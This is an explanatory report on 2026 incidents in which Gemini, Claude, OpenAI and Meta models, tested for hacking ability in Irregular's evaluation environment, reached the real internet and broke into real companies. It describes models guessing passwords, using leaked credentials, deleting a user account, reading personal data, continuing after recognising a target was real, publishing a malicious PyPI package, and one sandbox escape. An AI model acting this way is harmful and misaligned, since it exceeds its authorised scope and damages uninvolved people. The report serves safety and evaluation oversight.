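# Google's Gemini and the three companies it hacked during a May 2026 security test

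## How AI models are tested for hacking ability

In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini broke into the computer systems of three real companies during a hacking test. Irregular, the outside security firm running the test, had intended the model to attack only a made-up company on a simulated network, but the network was connected to the internet. Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18, as Sabin reported in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

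### Why developers measure hacking ability

A language model that writes software can also look for flaws in software. Once a developer connects it to a program that runs its commands and returns the output, the model can probe a network, try passwords and copy files on its own. The fear is that criminals or hostile states will use such a model to do work that now takes skilled people a long time, so developers try to find out how good a model is at hacking before they release it. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it needs a detailed picture of a model's abilities to design its safeguards, the filters and monitoring that block misuse of a released model. The concern is general in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, chose hacking as the subject of its first guidance on a single area of risk,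 *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

Google tests its models under written rules that tie a model's abilities to what the company must do before release. The version in force during the May test was Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. It relies mainly on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without countermeasures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Hacking has one such level, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

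Nobody can directly measure how much cheaper AI would make a cyberattack, so Google DeepMind uses a model's test results as a proxy. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company developed the tests. Staff took at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. They then asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. One weakness of this method is that only one or two specialists supplied the estimates for each attack.

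Google sets an "alert threshold" a little below the critical level to catch a model that might cross that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of extra countermeasures, but if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead. Google releases a model that has reached the critical level only after an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk, based on a written argument called a safety case. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed parts of the April update but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. Google's ability to move the alert threshold is an example of this reliance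 on internal judgment.

Gemini models had passed the alert threshold months before May 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it first, and Gemini 3 Pro was over it in November 2025. In its July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind reported that it ran additional hacking tests because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold, and that the new model remained below the critical level.

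The framework gives much less guidance on the safety of the tests themselves. Its countermeasures for the hacking level protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and limit misuse after release. Google requires the limits on misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. None of these countermeasures specifies how tightly a tester must seal the network on which an unreleased model practises its attacks.

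### From instructions to flag

Testers usually measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, a format that began as a competition for human hackers. They hide a piece of information, the flag, on a computer, and the model must break in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a collection of 40 such challenges, and has since added harder tests.

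Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a more elaborate scenario, which was behind most of the 2026 incidents. The scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's main database.

The tester first builds a test environment, a set of machines and a network used only for this test and meant to contain everything the model can reach. An environment sealed off from outside systems is called a sandbox. In the test environment, the tester sets up the fictional company, with a name, servers, files and user accounts. A convincing imitation may also need something that looks like a domain, the registered name that leads to a real company's website and other servers on the internet.

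Irregular's instructions gave the model the target's name and internal network addresses. Anthropic's instructions for its own models added that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. A professional hired to attack a client's network would also expect to be told the scope, meaning the systems they are authorised to attack. Anthropic later judged that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

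The model then works by issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. In Irregular's scenario, it has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn how the network is laid out, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Private keys are a type of credential, like the passwords and tokens that computers use to recognise authorised users. An attacker with valid credentials often doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. One attempt by one model is called a run, and a run of this scenario can last hundreds of turns. A transcript records each run, including the commands and the model's written reasoning.

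A model may fail a challenge nine times and solve it on the tenth, so Google DeepMind gives Gemini between 10 and 200 attempts at each one, depending on the difficulty and the model. It counts the challenge as solved if any attempt captures the flag. This lenient rule makes sense when the aim is to find out what a patient attacker could get from the model. Google built the challenges with a third party to test four skills: reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the first set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that chain several stages of an attack. Based on these results, Google placed it above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

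Gemini solved two of the 11 completed challenges using shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved them the intended way too, and kept the results. Such shortcuts are to be expected because the instructions don't prescribe a method, and a model that tries everything within reach will sometimes find an approach the designers overlooked.

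The tests have had to get harder quickly. On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. No model had completed the earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended company, until April. Harder tests also tend to be more lifelike. As Anthropic points out, a model can't reliably tell from a realistic target that it has left the simulation, because good simulations look real too.

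### Testing without safeguards

Developers commonly switch off a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. A filter that blocks attacks would give even a dangerous model a low score. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) compared its security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, with rivals. Google had tested its own model "without safety guardrails", but competitors' versions later than Claude Opus 4.6 refused the tasks in one of the comparisons, so it did not measure their skill. The AI Security Institute also disabled the safeguards on the OpenAI models, and warned that its results do not reflect how the public versions perform.

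Models may retain some restraint during hacking tests. In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the company had removed the classifiers (separate programs that screen for misuse) and the usual monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions without that training, but did not use them in these tests. Still, safety training is a weak barrier in a hacking test. Testers instruct the model to attack and may also tell it that everything it encounters is fake, so a model trained never to break into a real company has little reason to hold back from one it believes is fake.

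When a model is tested without safeguards, containment is nearly the only protection against harm. Anthropic acknowledges that running without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

Irregular argues that testers cannot always contain a model by disconnecting it from the internet, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can lose the realism that makes its results useful. Google's setup for Gemini 3 Pro allowed the model to search the web, while Anthropic says that most of its test environments have no internet connection. A developer and its evaluator therefore need to agree, for each test, on whether the model will have internet access. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully done so.

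Monitoring the model is a poor substitute for sealing the network. Ordinary security monitoring looks for attacks, which make up nearly all of a hacking test. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of the models' legitimate moves as suspicious. An alarm therefore has to detect when an attack is aimed at the wrong target, which requires knowledge of how the particular test is built.

### Sandbox escapes and open connections

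Press reports have used "escape" and "breakout" for two different things. In a sandbox escape, a model defeats a working barrier. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the other kind of case, a model uses a connection that someone left open by mistake. Anthropic puts its own incidents in this second group because its models reached the internet "via an open path". Irregular took the same position on the incidents it had investigated by August, telling CNBC that they "did not involve a sandbox escape", as Globes reported in *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). An Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the Gemini intrusions had the same cause.

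From the start, headlines blurred the difference between a model breaking out of a test environment and a model finding it open. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) was about models whose test environment was already open. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) had a summary beneath the headline that blamed a misconfiguration, or setup error, by Google's testing partner. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) was more accurate, noting that the details "point to human error".

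The route makes no difference to the company that gets hacked, but an escape and the use of an open connection are evidence of different things. An escape shows that a model can break through the isolation around it and will do so in at least some circumstances, which casts doubt on every other sandbox of similar strength. Use of an open connection is mainly evidence about the people who set up the test. However, a model that reaches the internet by accident may still notice where it is, and whether it then stops is evidence about the model.

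### Irregular and the market for outside testing

Irregular is an Israeli company with about 35 employees, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, among other models. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, and Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Globes, they met at debating championships; Lahav had worked in AI research at IBM and Nevo in Google's research department. In September 2025, Irregular announced an $80 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, at a reported valuation of $450 million.

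Developers with large security teams still hire third-party evaluators because, according to Anthropic, outside firms supply a wider variety of scenarios than one company could build and provide an assessment independent of the people who made the model. Google DeepMind says that its external testers choose their own methods and that it checks their findings against its internal results. It did not name the testers in its Gemini 3 Pro report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also has a section on independent external testing for cybersecurity.

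Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. It usually has about 48 to 72 hours to do this. Reusing scenarios across clients saves labour and lets an evaluator compare rival developers' models on the same task, but a mistake in one scenario can affect every developer whose models are tested on it. Irregular traced the incidents its clients disclosed back to a single scenario.

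## Two faults in Irregular's test environment

Irregular later traced the incidents to its malicious-employee scenario, which it had built because its clients and analysts considered such an attack an important risk. Companies put much of their security at the edge of the network to keep outsiders out, but a malicious employee starts inside. Such an employee usually lacks hacking skill, which a model might supply.

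Each stage of the attack builds on the one before. For example, a private key left in a shared folder or in old code may let the model log in to a server from which it can reach the database. A model that gets stuck at one stage has to find another way to reach the next.

The model's instructions identified the target by both name and internal address. An internal address normally works only within the private network that assigned it, whereas any computer with an internet connection can look up a name, and the result depends on who has registered it. A model that used only the address therefore stayed in the simulation, which Irregular says happened in the vast majority of runs. In a handful of runs, models targeted a real domain with the same name, although their instructions didn't tell them to.

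Two faults made this possible. The test environment had a working internet connection, and the made-up company had the same name as a real one.

### The open connection

Models got out of the test environment by at least three routes, according to Anthropic's reports on its own incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had direct internet access from the environment where it ran its commands. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went out through their target machines, which also had internet access. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, using credentials it found inside the test. A single missing rule at the edge of the network might explain all of this, but Irregular has not published the configuration.

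Irregular and its clients all publicly describe the open connection as unintended, but they explain it differently. OpenAI (2026) gave the simplest explanation on August 4, writing that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" and that a misconfiguration had let its models out. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In the same post, OpenAI described another test that had gone wrong, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would, so OpenAI evidently does not describe every hacking test as isolated.

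Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company's contractor. Some in Congress also questioned Meta's own containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards, in a letter to the company published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026).

In its July 30 post, Anthropic gave two different explanations for the open connection. One passage attributed it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and another described a misconfiguration that neither company had known about until that month. In a misunderstanding, the two sides have different ideas of what the setup should be. For example, the developer might expect a sealed network while the evaluator, whose tests often use the internet, builds an open one. If the problem is a misconfiguration,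 both sides want a sealed network but somebody fails to seal it. By September, Anthropic was calling the cause "a configuration error in the outermost layer" of the evaluator's environment.

Irregular's post is compatible with either explanation. The company says that internet access "was unintentionally made available", but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. It does not say whether this scenario was one of them. It plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with the client "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that the two sides had different expectations. Irregular was more definite about the Gemini test, telling The Wall Street Journal that the model was not supposed to be able to get online, as Sabin reported.

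Sabin's anonymous source instead described the tests as typically connected to the internet, with ambiguities about how each side expected them to run. In *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, unnamed industry executives similarly said that testers want models "connected to the real world". If this is right, isolation was an exception that one party had to request and another had to set up. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unqualified statement that its tests were meant to be isolated, unless Irregular usually allowed internet access but had agreed to isolate OpenAI's tests.

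Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave the most specific explanation on November 3 at a Bloomberg conference in London. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report, he said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, mentioned time pressure, and said that the company had corrected the problem the same day. His remarks would reconcile most of the other accounts. If staff have to set up isolation separately for each test, failing to do so leaves the connection open. A developer that assumes the tests are isolated has no reason to ask, and tells its model in good faith that there is no internet.

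Time pressure plausibly contributed, since Irregular works to short deadlines and varies the settings between simulations. But it explains a mistake in one rushed batch better than it explains a connection that models from several developers found open over months. Lahav's "same day" can only mean the day Irregular learned of the problem, because Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January 2026 and Meta's from early July.

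Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought either side could have caught the open internet connection. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), he said that blocking internet access is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular says the incidents were very hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a reasonable defence for missing the attacks but a much weaker one for missing the connection, because a tester can check for that before the model starts by trying to reach an outside server from inside the environment.

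Anthropic acknowledges that the measures it and Irregular could have taken include carefully validating every internet path and monitoring the logs live. Checking every path matters because the models found different routes. A check from the model's own machine would have exposed the direct connection that Opus 4.7 used, but it could have missed the route through the target machines. Any simple check could also miss an exit that works only with the right credentials.

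### The name collision

Irregular says that before it uses a name for a made-up company, it typically runs a background check that no existing company or website has that name. In this case the check failed. Irregular attributes the failure to human oversight and says that the real domain "was not widely known".

Irregular has not said what the check involved. An ordinary web search can easily miss an obscure site. A lookup in the registries that record who holds each domain would find the site however obscure it was, provided the tester tried the right ending, such as .com or .io. Irregular's explanation therefore suggests that its engineers relied on some kind of search.

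Even a thorough check can go out of date, because somebody may register the name after the tester has built the scenario. Irregular acknowledges this and says testers need to recheck names before each run. In this case, though, the domain probably already existed, because Irregular says its initial review failed to identify the connection.

The accounts also differ on how close the match was. Irregular and OpenAI say that the made-up name coincided with a real domain. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that its model had broken into a real company whose website used the same name. Sabin says that the fictional target in Gemini's test shared its name with a real company. Anthropic wrote in July that an active domain shared the name, but in September it called the real company's name "nearly identical". Both descriptions could be true if the web address matched exactly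 and the company's full name did not.

Any invented name has many more near matches than exact ones. Irregular reports that in one run a model went to another site with a somewhat similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted publicly. Checking for exact matches would not have prevented that.

Irregular was also unlucky in which domain its engineers hit. The site lacked several common security practices, and Irregular says that most leading models could easily exploit it. If the site had been better defended, the same mistake might have led only to some failed login attempts.

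The name collision could go unnoticed for a long time because a model didn't need the name while it was making progress with the internal addresses. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It only then searched for anything else belonging to the company and came across the real company. Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief, said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that models sometimes strayed only after hundreds of steps.

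In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after something went wrong with its intended target. Opus 4.7 could not find the flag there. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 knocked its target offline by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. That model then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. An impossible task gives a model a reason to try everything else within reach, though it doesn't open a connection to the internet.

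### A made-up name that leads to a real site

A hypothetical example shows how the faults combine. Suppose an evaluator invents a haulage company called Harrowmere Freight, with the domain harrowmere.example. (Domains ending in .example are reserved for illustrations, but imagine that a real company could have one.) In the instructions, the evaluator gives the model the company's name and the internal address of its file server, 10.20.0.15, and tells the model that there is no internet access.

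The model tries the file server and gets no reply, because the simulated machine has crashed. It guesses that Harrowmere may have other machines and looks up harrowmere.example. Because the connection is open and a real haulage firm owns the domain, the lookup returns the address of that firm's website. The model opens the site and finds lorries, the right name and a staff login page, all of which a well-built simulation would contain. It guesses an administrator's password, gets in, and copies the customer database to search it for the flag.

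| Step | Does it need the open connection? | Does it need the name collision? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated file server does not reply | No | No |
| The model looks up the company's name on the real internet | Yes | No |
| The lookup leads to a real firm's website | Yes | Yes |
| The model takes the site for its target and breaks in | Yes | Yes |

If the evaluator had sealed the network, the collision would have done no harm, because the model could not have reached the haulage firm through harrowmere.example. If the evaluator had left the network open but picked a name that nobody owned, the lookup would have returned nothing and the firm would have been safe from this attack. But the model would still have had an open connection, a broken target and an instruction to find the flag.

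Anthropic's incidents include real cases of this kind. Its internal research model lost its target and scanned other machines on the internet, roughly 9,000 according to Anthropic, until it broke into the systems of a company unrelated to the test. The model did not reach that company through a shared name.

Mythos 5 did damage through nearly the reverse of a name collision. In its test, a document told the fictional company's staff to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the name was free. The model registered the name on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under it, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers meant models to solve the challenge by planting a package, though it finds this plausible. The solution would have been harmless on a sealed network with an imitation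 registry.

Better names would therefore have prevented only some of the intrusions. Anthropic believes none of its four intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### What Irregular and its clients have not disclosed

Neither Irregular nor its clients have said when the connection was first left open, though the January case shows that it was open by then. It is unclear whether one error persisted from then until July or whether staff left out the isolation controls each time they set up a test. A single lasting error would point to a lack of checks on an existing system, while repeated omissions would mean that the setup procedure was faulty. Lahav's remark that the controls were not configured "for the tests", as EconoTimes paraphrased it, fits both explanations.

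The list of affected tests is not public either, and the companies' statements about it conflict. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and it later said the fourth occurred in another challenge within the same environment. OpenAI also refers to a shared testing environment, and Irregular had told it about incidents there involving other developers. If the fault lay in an environment that hosted many scenarios, any test run there may have had an open connection, even if no model used it.

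Developers could not easily work this out from their own records. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the review had missed, including the one that involved the January intrusion.

Outsiders cannot tell how readily the models left the test environment, because they don't know which tests had an open connection. Irregular puts the incident rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of all advanced simulations, and has not published the total. Anthropic's first review found six runs with intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Both figures may include many runs in which the model had no working connection. If only a small share of runs had one, the rate among those runs was much higher than either figure. Irregular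 has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but as of November 3 it had not announced a publication date.

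## May 2026: Gemini enters three companies' systems

In the May test, Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company's software inside the test environment. Gemini instead got into protected systems at three real companies. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two it found working credentials in a public repository, where programmers store and share code. Sabin took these details from The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story.

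Nearly everything public about the intrusions comes from the Journal's article and a short statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. Most other outlets repeated one or both, so their agreement adds little confirmation. For example, Milwaukee Sun's *Gemini accessed three companies in first known Google AI breakout* cites the Journal for how Gemini got in, and Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) repeats The Verge's summary of the Journal's article.

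### Guessed passwords and exposed credentials

Adkins told the news agency AFP that Gemini was going through a standard evaluation when it came across publicly available material on the web and "guessed credentials" for sites that it took to be part of the exercise (*Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Taken literally, this means that Gemini guessed the credentials for all three websites. The Journal gives a more specific account, in which Gemini guessed one password and found two sets of credentials. Kerns writes that Google confirmed details of the Journal's report. The two accounts are compatible if Adkins was using "guessed" loosely, to include trying a password found elsewhere.

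Google called the episode a case of "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports Google's position that Gemini was trying to complete its task and did not deliberately seek out victims. The methods make this plausible. Irregular's malicious-employee scenario requires a model to find and use exposed credentials, and Irregular says the same problem caused the incidents at all four developers, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). If Gemini was working on that scenario, searching for credentials was its assigned task, which it carried out against the wrong companies.

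Password guessing works when someone has chosen a predictable password and the website allows repeated attempts. Eight random lower-case letters and digits can form about 2.8 trillion passwords, which would take roughly 9,000 years to try at ten a second. But a factory default, a common word or the company's name followed by a year may well be among the thousand most likely passwords, which a program can try in under two minutes at the same rate. A public staff page may also supply the user names, which makes guessing easier. Website operators can make it harder by locking an account after several wrong passwords, slowing down repeated attempts, or asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

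Gemini's success suggests that the company had a weak password and little effective protection against repeated guessing. This would fit Irregular's statement that the real domain sharing its fictional company's name lacked several common security practices, but neither Google nor Irregular has said that Gemini guessed the password on that site.

Exposed credentials take even less effort to use. A program often needs a password or an access token to reach a database, and programmers sometimes write it directly into the code. If they upload that code to a public repository, anyone can read the credential. Deleting it may not help, because repositories usually keep earlier versions and somebody may already have copied it. The owner has to cancel the credential on the system that accepts it, which will otherwise continue to admit anyone who presents it.

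Sabin describes both methods as basic. Neither requires finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it, as OpenAI's models did on their way to Hugging Face. A patient person with little training could do either by hand. The intrusions show how little skill a model needs to enter a poorly protected company once it has an internet connection and mistakes the company for its target. They reveal little about the upper limit of Gemini's hacking ability, which Google measures with much harder challenges.

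### When Gemini stopped

"In all three of these instances, the model stopped," Adkins told AFP, without saying in that sentence when or why. Sabin writes that Gemini stopped as soon as it realised it had accessed real companies. Bot Mutiny, relaying The Verge's account of the Journal's report, says it stopped once it realised it had guessed its way into a real company.

So Gemini stopped only after it had gained access to three companies' systems with credentials it had no right to use. This is also the natural reading of Adkins's statement that Gemini still believed the websites were part of the test when it logged in.

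Google has not said what revealed to Gemini that the companies were real. Gemini might have found customer records too detailed to look invented, or a login page for a service unrelated to the exercise. It might also have detected something odd earlier and continued. The repository could have been a clue, since real projects tend to contain years of changes by named programmers, although a careful test designer could imitate that too.

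"Stopped" is also ambiguous. Gemini may have given up on the whole test, or it may have left the real website and gone back to the simulated network. Milwaukee Sun's paraphrase, that Gemini stopped its hacking activity, fits both possibilities. It is also unclear whether Gemini wrote down that it had entered a real company. If it did, the transcript contained a plain warning in May, about two months before Google found out.

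It also matters whether the intrusions happened in one run or in three. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, says they happened "on separate occasions", which suggests separate runs. A model normally starts each run with no memory of the others, so it could make the same mistake three times and recognise it three times. If two of the intrusions happened in a single run, Gemini would have identified one real company, stopped, and then broken into another, which would be much harder to describe as mistaken identity.

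### What Gemini may have seen

The summary of Kerns's article says that Gemini gained unauthorised access to three companies' data, but also that it reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it breached. These two statements seem to conflict. According to TechSpot, Google says the intrusions did no damage.

All of this can be true if Gemini was able to open the companies' data but left before copying the data it was looking for. But "retrieved" is ambiguous when the intruder is a language model, because a model reads a web page by taking in its contents as text, which the test software normally records in the transcript. If Gemini worked out where it was from something behind the login, at least a little of the company's private material had already reached the model and probably the test's records. Gemini could have avoided this only if the clue came from elsewhere, such as the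 site's public pages.

Google has not said which pages or files Gemini opened, or whether any of them held personal information. The transcripts should include the password Gemini guessed for one company and the credentials it found for the other two, and each company would have needed to change its own. Adkins said Google had made sure that the three "were made aware", but Google has not named them, so reporters cannot ask what they found in their logs.

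### One shared name or several

The press accounts disagree about how many fictional companies there were and how many real ones had matching names.

| Account | Fictional companies | Matching names |
|---|---|---|
| Sabin | One | One real company had the same name |
| Kerns | One | One real company used the same name |
| TechSpot | More than one | One match, in the case where Gemini guessed the password |
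| Kitson | More than one | A match on each of the three occasions |

Irregular's explanation covers only two real websites. One has the fictional company's name. The other has a similar name, and a model visited it in a single run and picked up publicly posted credentials. Gemini entered three companies' systems, so the explanation leaves out at least one of them.

TechSpot's version is the easiest to reconcile with Irregular's. Gemini would have guessed the password at the company that shared the fictional company's name. One of the two repository cases could be the site with the similar name, because both descriptions involve publicly posted credentials. The third company could have come up in the same kind of search. A model that searches public code for a company's name may find another organisation's files, and the credentials in them will open that organisation's systems even if its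 name is different. Kerns's account is consistent with this, since it says Gemini was trying to get information from the company with the matching name when it searched the repositories and found credentials for two companies. Anthropic's internal research model had also entered the systems of a company that had no connection with its target's name.

Alternatively, all three victims may have had the same name as a single fictional company. Companies in different countries or trades often share a name, and each would have its own domain, perhaps with a different ending. This would be consistent with Kitson's three matches, but Irregular describes only one matching domain.

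Kitson's version, as written, requires several fictional companies to have shared names with real ones. Irregular could have changed the name between simulations, but then its check would have failed more than once, and Irregular describes only one failure. Kitson's article, which reprints a report from the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, also says that Gemini "bypassed testing safeguards" to reach the internet, but the connection was already open, so there was nothing to bypass. The article is therefore weak evidence that three separate fictional names matched those of real companies.

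All of these reconstructions assume that Irregular's explanation covers the Gemini runs, which it may not. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company was still declining on August 7 to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. If Irregular left Gemini out, the similarly named site may belong to another developer's case, and two of Gemini's three victims would need another explanation.

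### What Google has not published

TechSpot reported on September 20 that Google had not identified the Gemini model involved. Sabin writes that the incident happened during routine testing before release, which suggests the model was not yet public in May. But Irregular usually runs at least one older model alongside a new one, and Kerns and Kitson both write of Gemini "models" in the plural, so more than one version could have carried out the three intrusions. Without knowing the version, outsiders can't tell whether people now use the model, or compare its behavior with the results Google publishes for each model.

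The number of runs is also missing. Three intrusions in 30 runs would mean Gemini readily left the simulation whenever it could, while three in 30,000 would mean the intrusions were rare accidents. A useful count would also separate runs with a working internet connection from those without one.

Google has also not disclosed how long Gemini spent inside each system. The statement that it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake could describe a model that logged in, read one page and left within seconds, or one that explored for an hour first. Google has given only the month of the incidents, though exact dates would help the affected companies' customers judge their own exposure.

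Most of these questions could be answered from transcripts. Anthropic's account of its own incidents includes how many actions a model had taken before it strayed from its intended target and what had gone wrong with that target. No similar details are public for Gemini, so it is unknown whether it turned to the internet because it was stuck or just because it had access. It is also unknown whether Gemini wrote that it had reached a real company or whether somebody later inferred this because it stopped.

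In Google's statement, Adkins called the exercise a "standard evaluation" but referred to Irregular as Google's "training partner". This may just be loose wording. But if Google also used such exercises to train Gemini, it would need to make sure that the training had not rewarded the model for breaking into a real company.

Later accounts have added little. Bot Mutiny's October 12 article relies on The Verge's September reporting. According to EconoTimes's summary, Irregular's chief executive spoke on November 3 about the missing isolation controls. Google's model cards and safety reports, which describe its hacking tests, would be an obvious place to identify the Gemini version and the number of runs.

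Perhaps the most important missing fact is whether anyone told Gemini that it had no internet access. Claude and OpenAI's models were falsely told this in their instructions. If Gemini was too, it had good reason to treat any website it could reach as part of the simulation. If it wasn't, the mistake is harder to explain, because Google had let Gemini 3 Pro search the web during hacking tests. A Gemini model might therefore reasonably expect to reach the real internet in such a test, including real companies that it had no permission to attack.

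## January to July 2026: intrusions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got from Irregular's test environment into real companies' systems in January 2026, four months before Gemini did. Other models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did the same before the end of July. Only Gemini's intrusions have a confirmed date in May, and several others have no published date, but news reports can make it seem that all of them happened that month. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, dated the Gemini hacks to May and mentioned "similar incidents" at the other three developers in the same sentence without dating them.

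The developers have disclosed very different amounts of detail. Anthropic has described each step the model took in parts of its runs, while OpenAI published a few paragraphs and Meta a short statement. Irregular, whose environment all the models used, gave no dates for the intrusions. Woodward, an outside expert quoted by The Record, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

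Anthropic's four cases involved seven runs, all in tests it regularly carries out before releasing a model. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### January: an early Claude Opus 4.6

The early version of Opus 4.6 had knocked its target offline, and a fault in Anthropic's testing software blocked the model's command to end the run. According to Anthropic, the model then tried other permitted ways to reach the target. When those failed, it explored its surroundings and found the open route to the internet.

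There it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and mistook it for part of the exercise. A password in a file on the machine gave the model administrator access. The model collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make it easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

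About 900 actions into the run, the model wrote, correctly, that the machines it was finding probably weren't part of its challenge and could be random computers in the cloud. It carried on anyway, and a few hundred actions later it was again describing such machines as part of the exercise.

Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about its other three, largely because the model tried to give up eight times. That is a reasonable judgement about the model, but it still gained administrator's powers over the organisation's systems, weakened their settings and exposed somebody's personal information.

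The failed command is also relevant to who was responsible, because if it had worked the first time, the run would presumably have ended before the model reached anyone's system. This intrusion therefore depended on both a fault in Anthropic's software and the open connection in Irregular's environment.

### April: Claude Opus 4.7 attacks one company four times

In July, before finding the January case, Anthropic wrote that its earliest incidents dated to April. It didn't identify them, but they were probably the four Opus 4.7 runs, because Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models it described.

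The model's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model discovered the real company with the same name as the fictional one at around action 1,816.

By action 1,861, the model had downloaded the email addresses of all the real application's users, and it counted 433 of them. It then read user data and found secrets in it, such as credentials. It also deleted a user's account and retrieved users' chat histories. About 150 actions after discovering the company, it lost access because the company's server stopped responding.

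The real company seems to have been a much easier target than the imitation. Finding it, breaking in and copying its list of users took only 45 actions.

Across the four runs, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials for the company's application and infrastructure and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic described this as the most serious impact it had found. Its post that month did not mention the deleted user account, which Anthropic reported in September.

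Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the closely studied run, the attack ended only when the server failed.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Anthropic has not given a date for the Mythos 5 run, but it must have taken place between April and July 23, when the company halted all its hacking tests.

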